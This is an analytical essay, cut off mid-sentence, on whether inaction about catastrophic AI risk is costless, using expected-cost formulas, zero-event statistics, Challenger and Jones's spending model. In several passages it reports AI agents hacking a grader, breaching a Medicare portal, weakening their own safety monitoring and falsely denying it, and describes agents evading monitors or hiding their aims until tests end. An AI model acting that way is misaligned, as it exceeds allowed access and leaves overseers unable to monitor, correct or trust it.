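# Precaution about unlikely but catastrophic AI outcomes, and whether doing nothing is free

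## The argument and its parts

Advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, for instance by escaping human control or helping a small group build a biological weapon, but nothing of the kind has happened yet. People who accept both points still disagree about what to do, and much of the disagreement is over whether society loses anything by waiting for clearer evidence. Some say it doesn't. Others reply that even a small chance of an enormous, permanent loss is already a harm, and that measures taken now would sacrifice little by comparison. Lawyers, economists and environmental regulators have argued over the same question for decades under the name of the precautionary principle, in areas such as pollution and genetically modified crops.

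The dispute over AI sharpened in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) called on AI companies, including Anthropic, which he heads, to slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to and had tried to hack the grader that scored their work. He conceded that the incident is easy to dismiss because it hurt no one and did little economic damage, but he argued that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that a few days earlier the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and the industry, accusing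 the company and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

Later that month the American writer Michael Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argued the opposite, that existing laws, modified where necessary, can deal with any threat from AI. He pointed to a rare agreement between President Trump and Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission. Trump had promised to look for the bad in AI through the ordinary criminal and civil courts, and Khan had noted that prosecutors can already charge companies and their chiefs over dangerous or unvetted products. Lind also objected to regulating AI as a single technology, because it is a tool with separate uses in defence, commerce and medicine. On this view, a government gives up very little by not writing a new body of AI law.

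The claim that doing nothing is free has two forms, which support opposite policies. The first is that no AI catastrophe has happened, so a government that took no special measures has lost nothing by its inaction. The second is that if companies and governments hold AI back, the world stays as it is, so waiting loses nothing. Both count only what has visibly happened, which leaves out dangers that have not yet struck and medicines that nobody invented. Amodei rejects both. He writes that his father died of an illness for which a cure came a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Anyone who shares that expectation cannot also treat a long delay as harmless.

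### Five premises

Set out in full, the precautionary argument runs as follows:

1. An AI catastrophe is possible.
2. The loss would be vast and irreversible.
3. Action reduces the probability of that loss.
4. Action costs little.
5. Delay forfeits the chance to act.

The conclusion is that governments and companies should act now. A critic can accept four of the premises and still reject the conclusion, so it matters which premise the critic disputes.

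To rebut the claim that a catastrophe is possible, a critic has to show that its probability is too low to matter, which is much harder than showing that the evidence is thin. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, Nicholas Decker (2026) sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least the next three years. Yet he accepts that the risk is real and describes how AI agents might evade the agents monitoring them for long enough to use biological weapons or convince governments that a nuclear attack is under way. His three-year estimate is therefore relevant to when to act, but it doesn't rule out a catastrophe. It is also consistent with Amodei's forecast of 6 to 12 months, which is about a crippled internet rather than extinction.

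The second premise would fail if societies could recover from the loss or compensate the victims. They could for many AI harms, and in those cases Lind's reliance on the courts is reasonable. A company that expects to pay for a defective product has a motive to be careful. That motive weakens once the damage exceeds everything the company owns, since bankruptcy caps what it can pay, and no courts would remain after extinction. Another objection is that even if the loss is permanent, caution could cause a permanent loss too. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a LessWrong author writing as wolajacy (2026) argues that never developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Wolajacy says progress depends on steadily better chips and a surge of investment, and that a pause would scare off investors, who might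 not return. This prediction about investors is conjecture. AI funding did recover after collapsing in the 1970s and the late 1980s, though it took years.

Whether action reduces the probability depends partly on the kind of risk AI poses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong, and rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. This is plausible, but it shows only that some actions help. Decker argues that a pause by the leading companies alone would let the companies behind them catch up and would push everyone towards riskier strategies. If so, the pause would make a catastrophe more likely.

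Other measures may do too little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Eli Lifland, 2026) reports how the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effects of several proposed slowdowns. The group estimates that delaying one large training run by six weeks, while research continued, would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Any delay would reduce risk only if people used the time to make the systems safer.

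Critics challenge the premise that precaution sacrifices little by adding up what it would take away, including forgone benefits. This is a difficulty for people who expect AI to be powerful, because a more capable system might cause more damage, but more would also be lost in a year without it. Someone who expects little from AI would lose little by holding it back, but also has less reason to do so. Lind's article adds a more ordinary drawback in its subtitle, that rushed regulation is bad regulation.

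Delay loses nothing if acting later would work just as well. Amodei himself, for example, thought the pause that others called for in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak models of that time. He compares this to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now believes that an extra year or two spent on making AI safe could greatly reduce the risk. So a measure can work best if it is taken later, and waiting until then is not careless.

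But governments may need to start well before that moment. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who takes a day to say hello. He contrasts them with AI models, which could hardly program four years earlier and now write most of the software at the leading AI companies. The International AI Safety Report, which scientists prepare for governments, uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the resulting choice between acting on thin evidence and acting too late.

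### Expected cost and the break-even probability

The first four premises fit into a short calculation. The expected cost of a decision is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its loss. A person with a 1% chance of losing $1,000 each year has an expected cost of $10 a year, even though in any given year they lose either $1,000 or, far more often, nothing.

Take the simplest case, with a single possible catastrophe of probability p and loss L. If a government does nothing, its expected cost is p × L. Now suppose it can buy a measure that costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk. The probability falls to p × (1 − r), and the government pays C whatever happens, so its expected cost becomes C + p × (1 − r) × L. The measure is worth buying when this second sum is smaller than the first, and after cancelling the terms they share, that condition is

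C < p × r × L.

The right-hand side is the measure's expected benefit. Dividing both sides by r × L gives the break-even probability, above which the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

p* = C / (r × L).

A $10 billion programme that removed 10% of the risk of a $100 trillion loss, somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year, would break even if the probability of that loss were 0.1%. The product r × L is $10 trillion, and $10 billion divided by $10 trillion is 0.001. The programme's expected benefit would be $100 billion, ten times its cost, if the probability were 1%, but only $1 billion, a tenth of its cost, if the probability were 0.01%.

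All these figures are illustrative, and estimates of the loss vary enormously. The table shows how much the threshold moves when the figures change.

| Cost of the measure (C) | Share of the risk removed (r) | Loss (L) | Break-even probability (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10% | $100 trillion | 0.1% |
| $10 billion | 1% | $100 trillion | 1% |
| $10 billion | 10% | $300 billion | 33% |
| $1 trillion | 10% | $100 trillion | 10% |
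| $1 trillion | 50% | $100 trillion | 2% |
| $10 trillion | 10% | $100 trillion | 100% |

The $300 billion loss is roughly the scale of Amodei's captured internet. Against that danger alone, the same $10 billion programme is worth its cost only if the attack has at least a one-in-three chance of happening. In the last row, the measure is so expensive that only certain disaster would justify it. Whether the threshold is low therefore depends on the particular numbers, not on whether the outcome is called a catastrophe.

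Each form of the no-cost claim amounts to setting a term in this calculation to zero. Saying that ignoring the risk is free, because nothing has gone wrong so far, sets p to zero, so no measure is worth paying for. If holding AI back is said to be free, then C is zero and so is the break-even probability, which means any chance of catastrophe, however remote, would justify stopping AI for good. Neither zero has been observed, so anyone who uses one has to argue for it.

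The formula ignores timing. It compares taking a measure with never taking it, but the realistic alternative is often to take the same measure a few years later. If Decker is right about the next three years and a programme begun in 2029 would remove as much of the risk, a government's measure could pass the break-even test today even though the government would do better to wait. This is why the argument needs its fifth premise. The formula also assumes that a loss a thousand times larger is exactly a thousand times worse, which is convenient when calculating financial losses but disputable when human survival is at stake.

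### The precautionary principle

Governments adopted the best-known wording of the precautionary principle at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty ..." to put off cost-effective protection of the environment. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify inaction, but governments may still weigh costs. In 1998, a meeting of environmentalists at Wingspread, in the United States, produced a stronger statement. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not, drops the condition that measures be cost-effective, and adds that whoever proposes an activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". Applied to AI, the Rio wording would stop a government from refusing to fund the testing of models merely because nobody has proved them dangerous, while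 the Wingspread wording would require a developer to show that a model is safe before building it. Lifland comes close to the stronger rule when he proposes preventing existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. The physicist Freeman Dyson complained that the principle forbids any balancing of costs against benefits, a charge that fits Wingspread much better than Rio. The Wingspread wording can also be used against precautionary bans, because a ban that delays medicines threatens health too, and its proponents would then carry the burden of proof. Decision theorists have since developed formal versions of the principle for cases in which nobody trusts the probabilities.

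### Preparation and restriction

So far "action" has covered both preparation and restriction, which are very different. Preparation readies a society for failure while AI development continues, with measures such as testing, incident reporting and response plans. Restriction slows, limits or halts the development or release of AI. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, similarly distinguishes the ability to build new AI safely and the ability to measure its risks from "capability restraint", the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it.

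The argument is much easier to make for preparation than for restriction. A testing programme takes little away from people hoping for new medicines, so it costs little beyond its budget, and a government can end it if the danger proves imaginary. A response plan is useful even if other countries race ahead, whereas a pause by one company or country may only hand the lead to another. People who disagree sharply about restriction can also agree on preparation. Amodei, who opposes a pause, proposes legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded outside evaluators, a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI, and pacing of the most advanced development. Lifland wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible and considers the proposed speed limit too weak, but supports the risk assessments, audits and evaluators as they stand.

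Preparation may cost less but also remove less of the risk, so its low cost alone does not settle the matter. For example, no response plan helps after extinction. If the $10 billion programme removed only 0.1% of the risk of the $100 trillion loss, its break-even probability would rise from 0.1% to 10%, the same as for the trillion-dollar measure in the table, which removes a tenth of the risk.

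Restriction, by contrast, could have a large effect, but its cost is hard to state. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Anton Leicht (2026) thinks a pause would probably be a blunder, since a country might have to resume from a worse position. He is more sympathetic to pacing, which means choosing how fast development proceeds, but observes that no one knows what it would involve in practice. Until someone specifies the mechanism, nobody can estimate its cost or how much of the risk it would remove.

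The two kinds of measure can also overlap. A safety test is preparation if it only produces information, but it becomes restriction once a regulator has the power to block a model that fails. Amodei wants governments to have that power over both commercial releases and training inside companies. Lifland agrees but warns that the science of risk assessment is so immature that officials will still have to make contested judgement calls.

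Preparation may appeal even to people who care only about speed. John Thornhill, in The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026), warns that without stronger safeguards a disaster could set off a furious public backlash and regulatory overreaction. If he is right, a government that skips cheap measures now also makes it more likely that a frightened legislature will rush through expensive ones later.

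## What the absence of a catastrophe so far shows

The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is evidence that should leave everyone a little less worried than they would otherwise be, but it doesn't justify setting the probability of a catastrophe to zero. Surgeons and rocket engineers also have to estimate the risk of things they have never seen happen, and their methods give an idea of how strong this evidence is.

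### Estimating a risk from zero events

In the 1990s many surgeons were taking up keyhole operations and reporting that no patient had died. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that zero deaths among a limited number of patients doesn't mean zero risk, and recommended a shortcut called the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n trials, one can be 95% confident that its probability in each trial is at most about 3/n. A surgeon who has operated on 100 patients without a death can, with that confidence, rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 1% or 2%.

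The rule comes from asking how large a risk could be before a clean record became surprising. If every trial carries the same probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n the result is very close to 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues recommend this approximation only for more than 30 trials, so a shorter record requires the exact formula.

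AI's record is much shorter. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the four years since have passed without a catastrophe. Treating each year as a trial gives a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%, so this record rules out only annual risks above that level, and hardly anyone thought the risk was that high. Lowering the bound to 0.1% a year, a risk at which the $10 billion programme described earlier would still pay for itself, would take almost 3,000 years without a catastrophe. Counting days instead of years doesn't help, because the bound from 1,461 days is about 0.2% a day, which adds up to the same 53% over a year.

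The 53% figure is an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it, and using an upper bound in a further calculation can give misleading results. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe a newborn girl, the daughter of one of them, who tested positive for a metabolic disorder that affects about 1 baby in 250,000. The test was experimental, but it had given no false alarms in about 13,000 babies before her. If the false-alarm rate were zero, the girl certainly had the disorder. If it equalled the rule of three's upper bound, her chance of having it was only 1.8%, so a figure chosen out of caution made the danger look small. Winkler and colleagues instead averaged over the rates they considered plausible, given what experts knew about the test, and got a 5.3% chance. Likewise, an expected-cost calculation for AI should use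 an average over the plausible risks rather than the highest risk the record allows.

An average requires an opinion to start from, which Bayes' rule then revises. Each hypothesis gains or loses credibility according to how probable it made the events that followed. Take someone who gives even odds to two views, that the annual risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% and that it is 0.01%. The chance of four quiet years is 0.99⁴, or 96.1%, on the 1% view and 0.9999⁴, or 99.96%, on the 0.01% view. This person's confidence in the 1% view should now be

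0.961 / (0.961 + 0.9996) = 0.49.

Confidence that the annual risk is 1%, rather than 0.01%, has fallen from 50% to 49%. This lowers the average annual risk across the two views from 0.505% to 0.495%, too small a change to affect any realistic decision. It would take about 300 years without a catastrophe for confidence in the 1% view to drop to 5%. The table repeats the calculation for other annual risks, each time starting from even odds against 0.01%.

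| Annual risk | Chance of four quiet years | Confidence in this risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 40% |
| 1% | 96% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 49.9% |

The absence of a catastrophe so far is strong evidence against predictions that one would happen within a year or two, but very weak evidence against estimates that put the risk at 1% a year.

Winkler and colleagues show that supposedly neutral starting assumptions give very different estimates when an event has never occurred. If every annual risk from 0% to 100% is considered equally likely at the outset, then after four years without a catastrophe, the chance of one in the fifth is 1 in 6. Another standard assumption gives 1 in 10, and a third gives zero. These assumptions are also unrealistic, since they put half of the probability on risks above 50%. With a record as short as AI's, nearly all of an estimate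 has to come from other things people know or believe about the technology.

### A risk that changes over time

These calculations assume that the risk is the same every year. That is a fair assumption for natural disasters, and it makes a long record very informative. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) concluded from humanity's survival for at least 200,000 years that natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, almost certainly have less than a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any given year, and probably less than 1 in 87,000. They add that no similar guarantee covers dangers our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear or biological war. Advanced AI is also a danger of this kind.

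When a risk changes over time, a period without a catastrophe is evidence only about the average risk during that period. Suppose the annual risk from AI was 0.1% in the first year and has doubled every year since. The chance of a catastrophe in the first four years would have been only 1.5%, so the absence of one would be unsurprising. If the doubling continued, the chance over the next four years would be 22%.

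Those growth figures are invented, but the systems have changed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the February 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. Agents have improved a good deal since. A chatbot that loses track of its work after ten minutes can't seize control of anything, however badly it behaves, so its harmlessness is weak evidence about an agent that can work for days. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about treaties. If a treaty restricted development and no incidents followed, it would be far from clear that development without the restrictions would be safe too.

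### The anthropic shadow

Extinction raises a further difficulty, because nobody would be left to record it. People who look back on their history will always find that they survived, whether the dangers they faced were large or small. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that estimates based on past frequencies understate the risk of events that destroy observers, because those estimates leave out the histories that nobody could have lived to observe.

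An earlier paper, by Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, contains a simple model of the effect. Imagine 200 planets like Earth, each with a 50% chance of a gigantic volcanic eruption, and suppose that intelligent life survives such an eruption one time in ten. About 100 planets have an eruption, and people remain on 10 of them. The other 100 planets are unharmed. Only 10 of the 110 inhabited planets have an eruption in their past, so their inhabitants would put its probability at 1 in 11 when it was really 1 in 2. In general, if a catastrophe has probability P and people survive it with probability Q, the share of survivors with a catastrophe in their past is

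PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

In the example, the true probability is 5.5 times this share. That ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković concluded that past survival is no guide to events that nobody could survive.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but denies that it reveals a bias. The model predicts what survivors will see given a known risk, but real observers have to infer an unknown risk from what they see, and their long survival is itself evidence that the risk is low. With the same one-in-ten chance of surviving each eruption, people on a planet with a 50% risk of an eruption in every period have about a 0.25% chance of surviving ten periods. If the risk is 1 in 11, the chance is about 43%. Survivors should therefore strongly suspect that they live on a safer planet. Thomas shows that this inference cancels the correction for unseen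 histories, so the observed frequency is a sound estimate.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches Earth from a safe distance and could have seen its people die out. The Martian would take a long quiet history as a sign of low risk. Thomas thinks people on Earth should draw the same conclusion, because they have the same evidence about eruptions. This seems right, though Thomas acknowledges that it depends on disputed choices about how to reason from one's own existence.

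Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their own results for the bias known as the anthropic shadow. They modelled several ways in which early humans might have become able to study their past, and in the simplest of these, accounting for the bias raised their upper bounds on the extinction rate by a factor of two at most. Survivors on a very dangerous planet would mostly look back on short histories, so a history of 200,000 years would still be surprising. The bias became severe only if intelligence always takes about the same, very long time to develop, which they consider implausible.

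This dispute hardly matters for AI yet. Even if Ćirković and colleagues are right, the shadow can at most cancel what people learned from the absence of a catastrophe so far, which was one percentage point in the example above. The shadow also applies only to events that leave no observers. An AI disaster that killed a million people would have billions of witnesses, and so would a failed attempt at something worse. A commenter on *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the shadow a weak argument even for asteroids and supervolcanoes, because scientists know of few, if any, cases in which humanity almost died out.

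### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. All 24 earlier shuttle missions had returned safely. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986) that NASA's working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He remarked that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

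Twenty-four safe flights in a row were not enough to settle this disagreement. The chance of that record was 79% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, and almost 100% if it was 1 in 100,000. Someone who began with even odds between the two estimates should still have been 44% confident in the engineers' figure just before Challenger's final launch. The loss of Challenger would then have raised that to about 99.9%. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions in all and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68 flights.

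The shuttle engineers had better evidence than a count of shuttle flights. A safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 launches of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs, and that special care might bring the risk below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. There is no comparable record for superhuman AI systems.

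The shuttle flights had also produced warnings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the disaster to the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Neither NASA nor the boosters' manufacturer, Thiokol, had expected hot gas to touch these rings, but after the second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eaten into one of them. Later flights caused more damage, and NASA and Thiokol raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable in response. In January 1985, on the coldest launch yet, gas got past seals in four joints. Challenger took off in even colder weather, and according to the Presidential Commission, the people who approved the launch did not know the recent history of the seals.

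NASA officials claimed a safety factor of three for the space shuttle's O-rings because, in a test, a ring failed only when it was cut three times as deep as the erosion seen in flight. Feynman replied that if a bridge's beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. He compared relying on earlier flights to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

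*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses the loss of Challenger to argue that AI could also bring clear benefits and no major harm until a sudden disaster. The comparison is fair up to a point, but evidence of the shuttle's danger had been accumulating for more than four years before the launch, and NASA's mistake was to count safe landings while explaining away the damage.

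### The sceptic's case

Challenger also supports the best argument for doubting that an AI catastrophe is likely. Feynman held that unless a risk is very small, a reasonable number of flights will reveal problems and near failures. If this is true of AI, smaller disasters should come earlier and more often than a catastrophe, so their absence is evidence of safety.

The absence of lesser disasters can greatly lower an estimate of catastrophic risk. Suppose we should expect a hundred lesser disasters, each killing dozens of people, for every AI catastrophe. If the annual risk of a catastrophe is 1%, there should be about one lesser disaster a year, and the chance of seeing none in four years is about 2%. If the annual risk is 0.01%, that chance is 96%. Someone who began with even odds between these two views and saw no lesser disasters in four years should now give the 1% view a probability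 of about 2%. The absence of a catastrophe alone would have lowered that probability only to 49%.

People reason this way about computer security too. Dan Geer, a security specialist writing for USENIX, a computing association, said that when experts warn of a "Digital Pearl Harbor", the public replies that if it were that likely, it would have happened by now, and that every quiet day makes it more likely that it never will. The public is right that each quiet day should lower the estimated likelihood of such an attack, but only slightly, unless smaller attacks are missing as well.

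The argument assumes that the ratio is a hundred to one and that small and large disasters have the same causes. The second assumption is plausible for blunders by AI agents and for criminals who use AI as a tool. It is less plausible for a system that conceals its aims, because such a system would avoid small disasters that might lead people to shut it down. If a system behaves well only until it can succeed at something worse, its earlier good behaviour is not evidence that it is safe. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

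Sceptics can add that machines tend to become safer as engineers gain experience with them. By Feynman's count, the shuttle's main engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half of that time, as engineers found and fixed faults. But those engineers were working on one design, whereas AI companies keep replacing their models with more capable ones, which may have new faults.

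### Warnings that did not come true

If a way of thinking keeps producing predictions of disaster that fail, people should trust its next prediction less. AI has a history of such predictions. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good wrote that people would more probably than not build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention they needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it that November after seeing no strong evidence of any. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a charity, asked companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the companies carried on and no catastrophe followed.

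How much these cases count against the people who gave the warnings depends on what they predicted. Good gave a date, and he was wrong. OpenAI had only described possible abuses, and criminals have since used stronger models for some of them, including fraud and blackmail. The open letter gave no probability of a disaster in any particular year. A forecaster who put the annual risk of catastrophe at 50% had only a 6% chance of seeing four years without one, and deserves much less trust than before. One who put it at 10% had a 66% chance, and deserves only slightly less trust.

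A warning can also prevent the event it predicts by making people careful. But people can offer that excuse after any failed prediction, and a nine-month delay in releasing one text generator probably didn't prevent much.

Warnings would be easier to judge if they always came with dates and probabilities. Amodei's warning about a captured internet did come with a date. If September 2027 passes without anything of the sort, that should count somewhat against his judgement, but it is hard to say how much because he said only that it might happen.

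### The incidents of 2026

By 2026 some kinds of smaller harm were common, although the sceptic's argument requires them to be absent. According to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The paper calls even these totals severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the law requires them to report only those above a high threshold. In *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards*, Wray (2026) cites the latest rise as evidence that safeguards are falling behind.

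The totals are too crude to prove that. Use of AI grew faster than the number of incidents, so incidents per user may well have fallen. By OpenAI's figures, ChatGPT alone went from about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to about 800 million in October 2025. The lists also mix very different events. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* cites another database, the AI Risk Repository, which counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious people. Fraud committed with AI is a real harm but poor evidence about whether AI agents will escape human control. The same paper warns that if policy depended on incident counts, anyone who wanted to keep restrictions in place could cause incidents on purpose.

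The cases OpenAI published in 2026 are much closer to the catastrophe people fear. By 16 October the company had described 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*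 (2026).

Publishing these failures gives OpenAI and its competitors a chance to fix the causes, as the shuttle's engineers did with its engines. An optimist would add that people caught the failures while they were still small. But the rule of three applies to caught failures too. Even on the very generous assumption that all 19 published cases could have become catastrophes and that safeguards stopped every one, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than about 15% of such failures get through. No one outside OpenAI knows how many other cases it missed or chose not to publish.

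The damage to Challenger's seals was a precursor because it came from a fault that nobody had expected or understood, and the same fault later destroyed the shuttle. The monitoring cases are similar because OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation. They are also worrying because a company relies on monitoring to find misbehaviour. If agents can weaken it, a month with no reported misbehaviour may only mean that nobody could detect it. The Medicare breach is hard to describe as a success for anyone's safeguards, since the government concerned did not hear of it for about three months.

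Agents have exceeded their instructions, entered a system they should have stayed out of and given a false account of their actions. A serious loss of control would probably involve all three, so these incidents are precursors of one, even though people caught them. A sceptic can no longer deny that things have gone wrong on a small scale, but can still point out that no AI agent acting on its own has caused mass deaths or crippled a country's infrastructure. Anyone who thinks the annual risk of catastrophe is 20% or 30% has to explain why nothing of intermediate size has happened. One such disaster would raise a sensible estimate of the risk far more than another hundred minor incidents. That estimate would fall if, over several years, agents became much more capable while their failures became rarer and milder, under monitoring they could not switch off.

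## Calculating the expected cost of an AI catastrophe

The record so far is consistent with an annual risk of either 1% or 0.01%, so any calculation of the expected cost of an AI catastrophe has to assume a probability. The size of the loss is easier to estimate, at least for lives, because governments already decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) uses the value US agencies place on preventing a death from road accidents or pollution to calculate how much of its income the United States should spend on making AI safer.

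### The value of a statistical life

Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so economists say that the value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million. This figure describes how people trade money against small risks. It is not the price of any particular person's life, and hardly anyone would agree to die for $10 million. Economists infer the value from surveys and from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. US agencies use about $10 million or a little more.

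At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones spreads the payment over several years because it protects perhaps 40 remaining years of life. If the danger will come within 10 to 20 years and money could remove it completely, paying 5–10% of income every year would be reasonable.

The loss of the whole US population, about 340 million people at $10 million each, would be $3.4 quadrillion, which is 34 times the $100 trillion loss used in the first section's examples. That lowers the break-even probability of the $10 billion programme from 0.1% to 0.003%, or about 1 in 34,000.

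This sum includes only people alive now, in one country. Longtermists, who think that effects on the far future matter most, often add the value of all the generations that extinction would prevent. Shulman and Thornley object in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that this argument implies humanity should reduce the risk even if that requires extreme sacrifices from the present generation, so a democratic government can't base its policy on it. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, which gives voters who don't care about the far future a reason to support it too.

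Jones also compares the risk from AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity when they faced a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The risk from AI may well be larger, since the median estimate in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. If giving up 4% of GDP was a sensible response to Covid, giving up a similar share might be sensible for AI.

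The comparison is suggestive but weak. As Jones says, there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount, and the pandemic was short. The spending also gave only partial protection, since 1.3 million Americans still died. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, adds that Covid killed identifiable people and the cost of responding was well defined, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and the benefit of spending is less clear. People also stayed at home because hospitals were already filling up, so their behaviour in 2020 is poor evidence of what they would give up to avoid a danger that has not yet killed anyone.

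### Jones's model

The model describes a typical person with income y, who spends an amount x on reducing the risk from AI and consumes the rest, c = y − x. At the end of the period, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. Those who survive enjoy the rest of their lives, which have value V, and a factor β slightly reduces that value because it lies in the future. The person chooses x to maximise

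u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V,

where u(c) is the utility, or satisfaction, that comes from consumption.

Another dollar spent on safety has a cost, which is the utility the person would have got from consuming it. Economists write this as u′(c). The dollar also has a benefit, the resulting fall in the risk multiplied by the value of surviving. A person should keep spending until the next dollar's cost equals its benefit:

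u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V.

This is the first-order condition. To turn it into a share of income, let s be x/y, and let η be the elasticity of the risk to spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c gives

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × βV/(u′(c)c).

The last term is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. Average US consumption was $56,000 per person in 2023, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of it. For the risk, Jones uses 1% over the next two decades. He thinks it plausible that η is at least 0.01, so that 1% more spending would reduce a 1% risk to 0.9999% or lower. The rough result is

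0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

which he reads as a case for spending at least 1.8% of GDP. One per cent of US GDP is about $300 billion, according to DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a newspaper column on his work, so 1.8% would be more than $500 billion.

The three terms are multiplied together, so an error in any one changes the result proportionally. If η were 0.001, the result would be 0.18%. Agencies have spent decades studying the value of a statistical life, but the figure of 0.01 is only a judgement.

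To go beyond this rough result, Jones specifies how the risk responds to money. If the country spends the equivalent of k years' GDP in total, the remaining risk is

δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)ᵏ].

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that removable share that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and the danger arrives in ten years. Spending one year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%.

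The March 2025 draft of the paper gives these results:

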